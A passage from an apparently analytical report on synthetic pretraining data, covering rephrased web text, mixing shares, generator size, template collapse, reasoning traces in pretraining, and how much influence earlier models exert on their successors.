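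The speed of the gain also suggests that it comes from practice. Models trained only on high-scoring FineWeb pages average 11.82. Replacing a tenth of those pages with synthetic text raises the average to 15.1, which is about two-thirds of the largest gain seen at any share. That tenth is only 2.1 billion tokens, rewritten from pages in the same collection by a small model with little knowledge of its own. A model could easily learn a new format from that much text, but it's harder to see how it could learn that many new facts.

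Niklaus and colleagues recognise the problem and say that the data's general quality must be separated from its resemblance to benchmarks. They also checked for leaked test questions by searching for runs of ten words or word-like units that appeared in both the training text and a benchmark. They found 735 matching documents per billion tokens in the rewrites and 841 in the original pages, which makes wholesale copying of test questions unlikely. The search is less able to detect paraphrased questions, because rewording breaks up exact matches even when the question stays the same.

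Practice with the format doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. The mixture with mathematics problems scored higher on all twelve benchmarks than the same FineWeb pages alone, which is the fairer comparison, although a few differences were tiny. Maini and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly, using human text. Less than 4% of an ordinary web collection was conversational, such as support pages and question-and-answer forums. Raising that share to 50% increased accuracy only from 43.2% to 44.1%, whereas their rewritten data typically adds three points or more. If seeing questions and answers were enough, the human forum pages should have helped more. But forum threads look much less like a benchmark than neat synthetic questions do, so the experiment probably underestimates the effect of format.

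A cleaner test measures how well the model predicts unseen human text, rather than how well it answers benchmark questions. Training on tidy questions and answers gives a model no obvious advantage at predicting a rambling blog post.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used this test. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights and measured each model's loss on human text from fourteen domains and on Wikipedia articles. The human part of the training data was unfiltered Common Crawl text. For the synthetic part, Mistral-7B wrote textbook chapters, rewrote web pages in clear English, or turned pages into questions and answers. Each kind of synthetic text made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training data.

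Models trained only on rewritten web pages did no better than models trained on Common Crawl, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds human text reached the same loss as Common Crawl models with a fifth to a tenth as many tokens. Results were similar when rewrites made up 67% of the mix instead of 33%. The proportion mattered much more for textbooks. A mix with 33% textbooks overtook Common Crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with 67% stayed behind it.

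The speed-up would probably be smaller for a developer whose human text was already clean. Rewriting raw Common Crawl into clear English removes menus, advertisements and broken sentences, which is part of what a good filter does. Kang and colleagues compare this kind of rewriting to aggressive filtering.

They then trained about 400 more models to find the best share. For clear-English rewrites, it was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the figure for rewrites. The 30% figure is approximate because the shares they list for this search jump from 20% to 50%, so they could have arrived at a value in between only by interpolating or by using their earlier runs at 33%.

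Niklaus and colleagues found the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, twice as much. The two studies differ in their human text, generators and formats, but a good deal of the gap probably comes from how they measured results. Training on human pages is direct practice for predicting human prose, and training on synthetic questions is direct practice for benchmarks made up mostly of questions. A developer who picks the share by benchmark score will therefore tend to choose more synthetic text than one who picks it by loss on human text.

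Kang and colleagues also found that synthetic text doesn't help because its vocabulary resembles that of the test sets. Common Crawl covered more words than the synthetic text and had word frequencies closer to those of the test sets, but it produced worse models than the best mixtures. They conclude that some trade-off between quality and diversity is at work, but can't say exactly what it is.

On model collapse, they describe their evidence as mixed. Models trained on rewrites showed no sign of degradation. Models trained on textbooks had higher losses, especially with little data, and Kang and colleagues see in this the pattern that the theory of collapse predicts. There is a simpler explanation. A model that has read only textbook chapters has never seen a forum thread or a court ruling, so it would predict them badly even if the chapters were flawless. Their own projections also fit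 collapse poorly. They fitted the loss of each mixture to a curve, which for a model of fixed size is

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how fast the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A version of the curve that also includes model size gives a lower E for textbooks alone than for Common Crawl alone. In any case, they trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, whereas collapse is supposed to build up over several.

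### Getting more from a fixed body of human text

If human text is running short, developers most need to extract more from the text that exists. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) at Stanford studied an extreme case, with 200 million tokens of human web text, a model with 300 million weights, and no limit on computation. They first trained on the human text alone, repeating it as often as it helped, and reached a loss of 3.55 on unseen web pages. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of the 164,000 documents as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss to 3.41, which means the model assigned about 15% more probability to the correct next token on average.

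Kim and colleagues convert this into data efficiency, the factor by which the human text would have to grow to give the same improvement. With 32 rewrites per document, the factor is 1.48, equivalent to starting with 296 million human tokens instead of 200 million. The rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens, or nearly 40 for each of the 96 million extra human tokens they replace. Generating that many takes little compute for a small corpus, but the gain had nearly stopped growing by 32 rewrites.

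Kim and colleagues made better use of similar text by joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, the megadoc of the title, with the original at the end. Developers normally shuffle the rewrites in with everything else, so the model gets no sign that 32 of them describe the same page. Megadocs raised data efficiency to 1.64. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first, possibly because reconstructing a detailed page from simplified versions is harder and more instructive than simplifying it.

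In a second version, they cut each page into pieces and had the generator briefly explain at every cut how the next piece follows from what came before. This reached 1.80 and improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by 9%, compared with 5% for ordinary rephrasing. Both versions showed fewer signs of levelling off as the number of rewrites grew.

Because the loss is measured on human web pages, practice for benchmarks can't explain these results. But Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens, and it may have added some of that knowledge to its rewrites. If so, the gains would come from the added knowledge rather than from better use of the human text. Kim and colleagues worry about this most for the rationales, where the generator has the most room to add ideas. They argue that knowledge transfer doesn't fully explain the gains, because the synthetic text helped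 more capable student models even more, and they cite earlier work in which models improved with text they had generated themselves.

One of those earlier methods is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It first finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as two articles about the same event. A model trained on the corpus learns to write the second document from the first, then produces new documents for another round of pretraining. The text generator learns only from the corpus, so this is close to the control that the Stanford experiment lacks. Its developers report that the new documents worked better than repeating the same corpus for an equal amount of computation.

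Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, address the same objection differently, by rewarding the generator for staying close to its source. Their method, SynPro, uses a generator with about 1 billion weights to either reword a page or turn it into another format, such as a question or a comparison. A rewording is rewarded only if its meaning is similar enough to the original's by an automatic measure, it keeps the original's structure, and it is no more than 25% longer. For other formats, a second small model checks whether the output is faithful to the source.

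SynPro also adapts to the model in training. Whenever that model stops improving, the generator goes through another round of reinforcement learning and produces a new set of rewrites. Part of its reward is an estimate of how useful a text would be at that point:

influence = loss on the text before an update − loss on the text after it

The update is brief training on a reference set. If this makes a synthetic text easier to predict, the text probably has something in common with the reference set, so learning from the text should also help with that set. The reward weights influence three times as heavily as either quality or faithfulness.

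Yu and Xiong trained models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion weights on a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla law recommends. They express the results in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same benchmark accuracy in a single pass. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the text. For the two larger models, it worked better than training on an equivalent amount of fresh human text.

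That last result deserves some suspicion. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and the accuracy scores come from nine question-answering and commonsense benchmarks. Yu and Xiong say the benchmarks don't overlap with FLAN, but the two look alike, and the reward steers the generator towards text that resembles FLAN. Fresh web pages aren't steered this way. Yu and Xiong themselves say the comparison with fresh text isn't like for like. Testing on plain web text, as Kim and colleagues did, would show how much of the advantage remains without the resemblance.

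### Does a bigger generator help?

Using a larger or more capable generator apparently doesn't improve the training data much, once the generator is competent enough to follow the instruction. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights as generators. The 8-billion model beat the smallest, and the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one for questions and answers and worse for plain rewrites. Maini and colleagues found a larger gain from 1 to 3 billion weights (47.3% to 48.8%) than from 3 to 8 billion (48.8% to 49.2%). They also tried generators from four developers. OLMo 2 7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores, produced the best training data, though the results for all four were within a percentage point of one another.

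Niklaus and colleagues put the threshold lower still. With the mathematics prompt, Gemma 3 generators scored 13.80 at 270 million weights, 15.31 at 1 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the model in training had 6.2 billion weights, except that a 12-billion-weight generator came out 0.21 points ahead. REWIRE's complicated prompt was an exception, as it worked better with a 4-billion-weight generator than with a 1-billion-weight one, but going to 27 billion brought no further gain. Generator size matters because it affects computing time. REWIRE used about 352,000 GPU-hours to write 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-weight generator, while FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens took about 14,700.

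Here, too, the benchmarks differ in ways the average doesn't show. As the Gemma generator grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, the trained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose steadily from 12.36 to 14.30, while its SQuAD v2 score fell from 53.81 to 42.08. The SQuAD v2 drop is more than enough to account for the largest generator's lower average. On the other eleven benchmarks together, its text was slightly better. A developer who wants sound mathematics in the training data might well have reason to pay for a larger generator, despite the lower average.

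### Template collapse

The best generator in the FinePhrase experiments was SmolLM2, with an average score of 16.55 over the four formats. Alibaba's Qwen 3, at the same size of 1.7 billion weights, came last of six model families with 14.49. This is surprising because Qwen 3's output looks better. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, all of Qwen 3's had a problem and a solution in their proper places, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In a larger sample of 10,000, Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right and SmolLM2 got 57.3%. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's mathematics problems contained no digits.

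Niklaus and colleagues blame what they call template collapse, in which a generator follows its instructions so consistently that its outputs all look alike. Of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, a heading with the word "Problem". Its outputs had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2's. Once the model in training has learned the template, it can predict those parts of the text almost perfectly and learns nothing more from them. Unlike model collapse, template collapse happens within a single generator's output and doesn't need successive generations of models.

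The other four families don't support this explanation very well, though it is plausible. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings, almost as many as SmolLM2, but averaged 14.72, barely above Qwen 3. Falcon 3 had only 476 and came second with 15.54. Over the wider set of experiments, Niklaus and colleagues report a real but weak correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and performance.

SmolLM2 may have had other advantages. The researchers point out that its fine-tuning included rewriting tasks. Some of its failures may also have helped. When SmolLM2 couldn't find a calculation in the page about Paul Revere Williams, it wrote a question with a short factual answer. That is close to what SQuAD v2 tests, and SQuAD v2 accounts for more than half of SmolLM2's lead over Qwen 3. To separate these explanations, one could keep Qwen 3's problems unchanged and vary only the headings and opening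 phrases. If template collapse were the cause, that alone should close much of the gap.

### Larger models, longer training, and who reports the gains

All of these experiments are small compared with a commercial training run. Niklaus and colleagues compared FineWeb pages alone with a half-and-half mix of FineWeb pages and tables, using models from 500 million to 6.2 billion weights. The gain stayed between 4.7 and 5.2 points at every size. But each model was trained on only 21 billion tokens. For the largest, that is about 3 tokens per weight, while recent releases have had hundreds or thousands. A model trained this briefly might gain more from clear, compact text than one trained on trillions of tokens.

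In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the advantage of a mix with 33% textbooks seemed to shrink as the model grew and the data stayed at 50 billion tokens. Larger models also tolerated a high share of rewrites slightly less well. These trends are suggestive at best, because the researchers extrapolated them to 400 billion weights from models with at most 3 billion.

The best published evidence from longer training runs comes from Maini and colleagues. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on a trillion tokens, about 50 times the Chinchilla recommendation, and models with 3 and 8 billion weights on 180 billion tokens. In each case, 40% of the text was synthetic. BeyondWeb beat lightly filtered web text by 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 percentage points at the three sizes, so its advantage didn't fade as models grew. At 8 billion weights, training on BeyondWeb for 23 billion tokens matched training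 on web text for 180 billion. Nemotron-CC's best synthetic data came second, 2 to 3 points behind BeyondWeb.

Variety mattered more in longer runs. A WRAP-style dataset containing only questions and answers helped early on, but its benefit then levelled off, while BeyondWeb's more varied text kept extending its lead over web text. This fits the format explanation for at least part of the early gains, since a model only needs to learn once what a question and answer look like. The results also suggest that the short experiments of Niklaus and colleagues may overstate the benefit of single formats.

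Maini and colleagues work for DatologyAI, however, and their paper states that the curation platform behind BeyondWeb is the company's product. Their comparisons with competing datasets also weren't quite equal. They made BeyondWeb by rewriting a selected high-quality part of DCLM, but for the WRAP comparison they rewrote pages from RedPajama, which is much less filtered. Cosmopedia had too few tokens for the full comparison, so they repeated it. Part of BeyondWeb's lead may therefore come from better source pages and less repetition.

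Outsiders can't easily check BeyondWeb's results, because DatologyAI hasn't released the data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts that they attribute to BeyondWeb, one for continuing a text and one for summarising it, and neither beat DCLM. But Maini and colleagues had used those prompts as examples of naive methods that BeyondWeb improves on, so the test doesn't count against BeyondWeb. Hugging Face also has an interest in the outcome, though a smaller one, because the generator that came first in its comparison is one of its own models. Unlike DatologyAI, it has published its data, prompts and code, so other researchers can rerun the comparison.

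The groups at Meta and Stanford, which don't sell a curation product as DatologyAI does, found that mixing in rephrased text improved prediction of human text, so the case for it doesn't depend on DatologyAI's numbers. However, the claim that the gains stay this large with hundreds of tokens per weight rests mainly on DatologyAI's own report.

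## How do reasoning traces enter pretraining?

Developers put reasoning traces into pretraining or midtraining as ordinary documents, so the model learns to predict every step of the reasoning as well as the answer. In published experiments, small models trained on traces early are much better at mathematics and code than models first trained on them in fine-tuning. Traces probably give the generator more influence per token than rephrased pages do, because the generator writes the reasoning itself instead of rewording someone else's.

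### From problem to training document

The usual process starts with problems that have known answers. A generator works through each problem, often several times, and a program checks its final answer. The developer keeps the attempts that got the correct answer, a procedure called rejection sampling. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) gives the mathematics dataset MetaMathQA as an example.

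The question, trace and answer then go into the corpus as plain text. In a test with instruction data, Ettinger and colleagues included the markers that separate a user's turn from a chatbot's. The midtrained model kept printing these markers, and its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer read its answers. The researchers used blank lines instead of the markers.

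Other developers start from a document and have a model think about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, print a one-sentence document about divisibility and the 1,054-token trace that a model with 7 billion weights wrote for it. Here are both, reworded and much shortened:

> 890 is the largest positive integer n such that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. Okay, why 890? Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves (−10)³ + 100 = −900, so the division is exact only if n + 10 divides 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900, which gives n = 890. Let me check. 890 is −10 modulo 900, so n³ + 100 is −1000 + 100 = −900 modulo 900, and 900 divides that.

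The answer is right, but the third sentence of the trace is wrong. The remainder doesn't have to be zero; n + 10 only has to divide it. The original trace contains the same error but then uses the correct condition, so it would pass a check of the final answer.

### Adding questions, traces and answers

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning can make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. The researchers trained four models, each with 8 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens per model. One was trained only on general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens. It came from a large varied set for one model, a small high-quality set for another, and both sets for the third.

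The large set is an NVIDIA collection of 336 billion tokens, with answers that average about 550 tokens. According to *EngGPT2*, whose developers used the same collection, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote it. The small set has 1.2 million examples from strong models, with answers that average over 10,000 tokens. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. The two columns of scores below come from different benchmarks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

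| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning | – | 34.01 |
| Small set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

Most of the early gain was in mathematics, where the large set raised the average score from 47.17 to 75.56. The average score on commonsense and reading tests rose by less than a point, although the score on RACE, a reading test, rose by nearly five.

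The model pretrained without reasoning data was still 17 points behind the best model after twice the usual fine-tuning. This doesn't show that fine-tuning could never close the gap. The other models had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. A normal fine-tuning run used 4.8 million samples, or about 48 billion tokens if the samples were as long on average as those in the small set. Doubling the run would then have added only about a quarter of the data the model had missed.

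Akter and colleagues also trained the models from the first and last rows with reinforcement learning. The gap between the two models lasted but didn't grow: on the eight benchmarks used at both stages, it was 20.8 points before reinforcement learning and 18.7 after. The researchers report that the gap continued to widen, but their individual scores don't support this.

The researchers conclude that variety matters more than quality in pretraining. Repetition may explain part of this result. The small set holds roughly 12 billion tokens, so it would have to be used about 16 times to fill a fifth of the training run. Its average answer was also too long for the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once in pretraining.

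Adding the small set to the large one did not change the average score after pretraining, but raised it by over 4 points after fine-tuning. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore miss some of the effects of training on an earlier model's reasoning traces.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the traces, because the models trained on them were also trained on many more questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026) comes closer, with a test on a model that has 600 million weights and was trained on an entirely synthetic corpus. Its developers retrained the model without the traces, keeping the same questions and answers and the same number of training tokens. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Factual recall hardly changed, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, dropped by 9.1 points.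 The overall effect is much smaller than the gains in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, though such a small model may benefit less from traces.

### Adding thoughts to ordinary documents

In the second design, which needs no problems or answer key, Wang and colleagues prompted a model to imitate an expert thinking through a document, focusing on the difficult parts. They then placed the model's output after the document. The model tended to write longer thoughts for mathematics and physics documents, so these subjects took up more of the training without anyone setting a quota.

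Two models with 8 billion weights were each trained on 100 billion tokens, one on plain documents and the other on documents with thoughts written by Qwen3-8B. The plain training set fit about three times as many documents into the same number of tokens, so roughly two-thirds of the other set was model-written. The model trained with thoughts averaged 43.9 on five benchmarks, against 26.2 for the plain one. The gap remained after both were fine-tuned on another 2 billion tokens of reasoning data. The model trained with thoughts then scored 82.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the plain one scored 33.8%.

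The threefold gain in data efficiency that Wang and colleagues claim doesn't count the text Qwen3-8B had learned from, some of which presumably reached the new model through the thoughts. The scores also depend on format, because four of the five benchmarks called for step-by-step answers and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer in it. In a version of the experiment with only 10 billion tokens of human text, the plain model scored 12.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer the program could read.

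Their midtraining experiments are more convincing because they include a control. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which already had extensive pretraining, on another 40 billion tokens before fine-tuning. The model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when thoughts were added to the documents and 59.8% when they weren't, the same score as with no midtraining. The improvement therefore came from the thoughts, although some of it could still come from practice in writing long solutions.

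The gain was smaller for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, whose score rose from 89.0% to 92.5% after 100 billion tokens of midtraining. Its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench did not improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama gained more because its pretraining had contained less reasoning-heavy text. Thoughts from a model with 1.5 billion weights led to higher scores on most tests than thoughts from one with 7 billion, so, as with rephrasing, a bigger generator wasn't clearly better.

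*Self-Improving Training &amp; Thinking* (2026) describes a variant in which a teacher model inserts thoughts between passages of a document without changing the original text. The model in training sees each thought before the next passage, much as with the explanations that Kim and colleagues placed between pieces of a web page.

### How much reasoning data, and when

In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 10 billion tokens to find the best mixture of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. The worked solutions came from a 277-million-token set. Web pages alone gave a loss of 1.785 on GSM8K solutions. The lowest loss was 1.608, with 20% worked solutions, and by 50% the benefit had almost disappeared. Worked solutions alone gave a loss of 7.513, after about 36 passes through the set.

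They also analysed a much simpler network mathematically. It learns single facts, each giving the result of one step, and chains of L steps, but only a fraction p of the facts ever appears in a chain. The aim is to use the remaining facts correctly in chains too. For a large enough set of facts, the best share of training weight for single facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × p

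If half the facts appear in chains, β is 50% for chains of two steps and 62% for chains of eight, so the formula gives longer chains less practice. Huang and colleagues explain that long traces use up the training budget, which makes broad coverage of individual facts more valuable.

In a further experiment, they kept the total amount of reasoning data fixed and varied when it was introduced. The loss was 1.744 when the data was included from the start, 1.853 when it was introduced 60% of the way through the run, and 2.411 when it was introduced at 80%. They recommend mixing it in from the beginning. But starting later also packed the same data into fewer steps, and the run that started at 80% ended with only worked solutions. They also did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that midtraining is the wrong place for reasoning traces.

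### What open recipes contain

The midtraining mix for Olmo 3, which was developed by a non-profit institute, has nine sets of reasoning traces, totalling about 8.3 billion of its 100 billion tokens. They make up about 0.14% of all the tokens used to train the Olmo 3 7B base model, compared with 20% in NVIDIA's experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote three of the sets, and GPT-4.1 edited a fourth. Judging by their names, others probably came from Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron.

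Ettinger and colleagues ran an earlier version of the mix with and without its traces and instruction data, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Including the traces and instruction data raised the mathematics average from 43.1 to 48.7 and the code average from 23.3 to 24.4, and every other group of tests improved. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the instruction data. In a smaller trial of the three newly written sets, the GSM8K score rose from 18.4 to 26.8, while the MMLU score fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

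Before Nemotron 3, NVIDIA had already added question-and-answer data to the later part of pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that data for code, mathematics and general knowledge didn't help with deeper reasoning, so NVIDIA generated more for logic, analysis and reading comprehension. *Nemotron 3 Nano* confirms that the model's pretraining also included fine-tuning data, and *Nemotron 3 Super* lists a synthetic pretraining collection that includes formal logic and economics.

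Solar Open, a model trained on Korean and English, uses far more reasoning data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 850 billion tokens of it in a midtraining mix of 1.15 trillion. The report gives the share as 64%, although those counts work out to 74%. The developers intend this stage to supply reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning can later recombine.

### Starting without traces

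Microsoft AI left synthetic text out of pretraining and began reinforcement learning with a model that had not seen reasoning traces. The model, MAI-Thinking-1, learned to write out its reasoning from feedback on tasks. Microsoft AI reports that its performance kept improving over thousands of steps and that it finally scored 94.5% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

After reinforcement learning, the model without early reasoning data in *Front-Loading Reasoning* scored 16.04% on AIME 2025, while Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0%. Akter and colleagues say that pretraining choices dictate the "final performance ceiling", which is too strong as a general rule. Their model had 8 billion weights and went through its reinforcement learning problems once. MAI-Thinking-1 is much larger, was trained on over 30 times as many tokens in base-model training, and had a midtraining stage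 that emphasised mathematics and code. Early traces seem to reduce the work needed in post-training, which matters most to developers who can't run thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

Even with this recipe, later models learn from earlier ones. Microsoft AI says self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own or an earlier version's output, helped sustain the long runs. Here, though, the text comes from Microsoft AI's own models and is used during post-training.

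### Why traces differ from rephrased pages

A developer can compare a rephrased page with its source. In a question set, the question and the final answer are fixed, but all the reasoning between them comes from the generator, including the choice of which approach to try first and when to double-check.

Some datasets are meant to pass on such habits. Two of the new Olmo 3 sets, one for mathematics and one for code, target seven thinking skills, including backtracking and evaluating one's own work. The team annotated mathematics and coding problems with common pitfalls and ways to verify an answer, then prompted GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write the traces. Few people would object to a model learning from OpenAI's models how to check its mathematics. But the moral-scenario questions in the Nemotron 3 Ultra data also have step-by-step reasoning, and those traces show which considerations a model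 raises and how it weighs them, in cases where no program can prove the verdict right.

A model's thoughts about a human-written document can include false claims that aren't in the document. Wang and colleagues print a trace that a model wrote about a news story on the rediscovery of a rare pheasant pigeon in Papua New Guinea. The model speculates that the bird might be flightless, then claims that pigeons are flightless in general. Neither idea is in the story, and the general claim is false. Wang and colleagues describe no step that checks thoughts for accuracy, and this trace has no final answer to check.

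Filtering traces against a known answer removes many bad ones but not all. Suppose a generator reasons soundly to the correct answer on 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, writing an argument to justify each guess. A quarter of the guesses will be right, so the filter will keep 70% of the traces, and one in seven of those will be unsound. Guesses rarely pass the filter when the answer is a large number, but a slip like the one about the zero remainder still does. The filter would also miss a trait that a trace passes on without any mention of it in the text.

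Traces also make pretraining harder to distinguish from post-training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses fine-tuning data in both stages, and the later data differs mainly in its chat formatting and greater focus on carrying out tasks with tools. *It's All Training* goes further and writes instruction-following into the pretraining corpus, so that its model needs no separate stage to learn it. If a developer later finds a bad habit that came from such data, repeating post-training from the base model won't necessarily remove it, because the base model may already have it.

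## Does writing more of the data give a predecessor more influence?

Writing more of the pretraining text gives earlier models more influence, but the number of tokens doesn't reliably predict how much. Model-written text has the most effect in contexts that resemble it, and it has an effect only where the generator continues text differently than people would. A small, distinctive dataset can therefore change a successor's behaviour more than trillions of tokens of reworded web pages. Earlier models can also shape a successor without writing any of its data, by choosing which human text to keep or by helping to design the training run.

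A model's influence on its successor isn't proportional to the number of tokens it writes, since post-training turns a base model into an assistant with less than 1% of the tokens. If 40% of the 17 trillion tokens on which Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large were synthetic, models wrote 6.8 trillion of them. That is about 150 times the 45 billion tokens in all of Olmo 3 7B's post-training, and 3,400 times the 2 billion tokens of reasoning data that Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune their models. If influence were proportional to tokens, earlier models' contributions to post-training would matter little.

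### Weight depends on context

A short derivation shows why influence isn't proportional to tokens. It is not a published finding, and it assumes an idealised model that predicts its training text perfectly. The text comes from several sources, such as human web pages and one generator's rewrites. Source i supplies a share aᵢ of the text, produces a given context c with probability pᵢ(c), and follows that context with token t with probability pᵢ(t | c).

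Across all sources, the context followed by t turns up with probability Σ aᵢ pᵢ(c) pᵢ(t | c), and the context alone with probability Σ aᵢ pᵢ(c). Dividing the first by the second gives the model's prediction:

P(t | c) = Σ wᵢ(c) × pᵢ(t | c), where wᵢ(c) = aᵢ pᵢ(c) / Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ(c)

By Bayes' rule, the weight wᵢ(c) is the probability that a text beginning with c came from source i. A source therefore has the most influence in contexts that resemble its own text. The table gives this weight for one generator, treating all other text as a single source.

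| Generator's share of the text | Likelihood of the context in the generator's text, compared with the rest | Generator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times as likely | 0.87 |
| 40% | Equally likely | 0.40 |
| 40% | A tenth as likely | 0.06 |
| 1% | 100 times as likely | 0.50 |
| 1% | Equally likely | 0.01 |

So a generator that wrote 40% of the text may have almost no effect on how the model continues a rambling forum post, while one that wrote 1% may account for half of the prediction in the contexts it specialises in.

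Long contexts make the source easier to recognise. If each token is on average 5% more likely in the generator's text than in other text, a 50-token context is about 11 times as likely in the generator's text, and a 100-token context about 130 times. Some text is recognisable much sooner. For example, three quarters of the mathematics problems that Qwen 3 wrote in the Hugging Face experiments began with the same heading.

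Adding more of a generator's text has little effect in contexts where its text already dominates. Doubling the generator's share from 20% to 40% doubles its weight where the context is equally likely in the generator's text and in the rest of the data. Where the context is 10 times as likely in the generator's text, the weight rises only from 0.71 to 0.87, and where it is 100 times as likely, from 0.96 to 0.99.

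Weight also has no effect where the generator and the other sources agree. For a single generator, the change it makes to a prediction is

change = w × (generator's probability − probability in the rest of the text)

If people and the generator both continue "In Denver, water boils at roughly" with 95 °C, the generator doesn't change what the next model learns to predict there, even with a weight of 0.87.

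Suppose that 1% of the training text consists of stories about AI systems that nobody is supervising. The system does its work properly in 90% of these stories, compared with 30% of such scenes elsewhere in the training text. In a context that is 100 times as likely to appear in the stories as elsewhere, the model would continue with proper work about 60% of the time, twice as often as it would without the stories. Experiments that add documents about AI behaviour to pretraining text rest on a similar idea.

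The formula also helps explain why small fine-tuning sets can have a large effect. Post-training accounts for about 0.7% of all the tokens used for Olmo 3 7B. If a conversation with a user is 1,000 times as likely in the post-training text as in the rest, post-training has a weight of 0.88 for that conversation. Its real effect is probably greater, because post-training comes last and includes rewards for good answers as well as text to predict. Synthetic questions and answers in the pretraining data also resemble these conversations more than most web pages do, so they may affect the assistant more than their share of the data suggests.

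Some measurements are consistent with this. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a human-written training set with rewrites in their four new formats, scores on SQuAD v2 rose by 11 to 19 points, while scores on HellaSwag changed by at most 0.2 points. The synthetic text contained many questions but few everyday scenes.

Real models aren't perfect predictors, though, and what they learn from one kind of text affects how they predict other kinds. Kang and colleagues found that reworded pages made models better at predicting ordinary human text, which couldn't happen if each source affected only the contexts it resembled. A generator's habits could spread the same way, so the formula may understate the generator's influence in unfamiliar contexts.

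### Who decides what in a synthetic document

The more decisions a generator makes about a text, the further the text departs from human writing. In most rephrased pages, as in the sentence about Denver, the facts come mainly from the source's writer and the format from the prompt's writer. For example, the FAQ prompt that Niklaus and colleagues use asks for questions in order from foundational to advanced. The generator still chooses the questions, judges which ones are foundational and decides what to leave out. Given a long article about a strike, two generators might write equally accurate FAQs, one opening with the workers' complaints and the other with the cost to the company.

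| Document | What the source and prompt fix | What the generator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased page | Most facts, and the format | Wording, emphasis, omissions and occasional additions |
| Textbook chapter | Topic, audience and type of text | Facts, examples, explanations and wording |
| Reasoning trace with a known answer | Question and final answer | The approach, every step, and when to check the work |
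| Reasoning trace on a moral question | The scenario, at most | Which considerations matter, how much, and often the verdict |

The difference matters most for questions on which informed people disagree. A rephrased essay on the fall of the Roman Empire mostly passes on a historian's view, while a generated textbook chapter gives the generator's own account. If the developer requests ten chapters for different audiences, all ten may lean the same way. A successor can also learn a way of reaching conclusions from a reasoning trace, which it could then apply to subjects the trace never covers.

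Niklaus and colleagues call the prompt the dominant factor in how well rephrased data works. Across twelve prompts used with the same 1-billion-weight generator, average scores varied by 3.5 points, from 11.81 to 15.31. Across six families of generators of roughly similar size, they varied by about 2.1 points.

That seems to give prompt writers most of the influence, but the result depends on which prompts one compares. Among the four new formats, the range was only 1.0 points, half the range between generator families. Much of the prompt's apparent importance comes from older prompts that worked poorly. The benchmarks measure skills such as school science and reading, so a generator could change the emphasis of every page about strikes without affecting the scores.

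A more direct test would run two generators over the same pages with the same prompt and train a separate model on each generator's output. Researchers could then ask both models questions that the generators answer differently. If the models differed in the same way as their generators, that would show that the generators had influenced more than the models' wording.

### Choosing text instead of writing it

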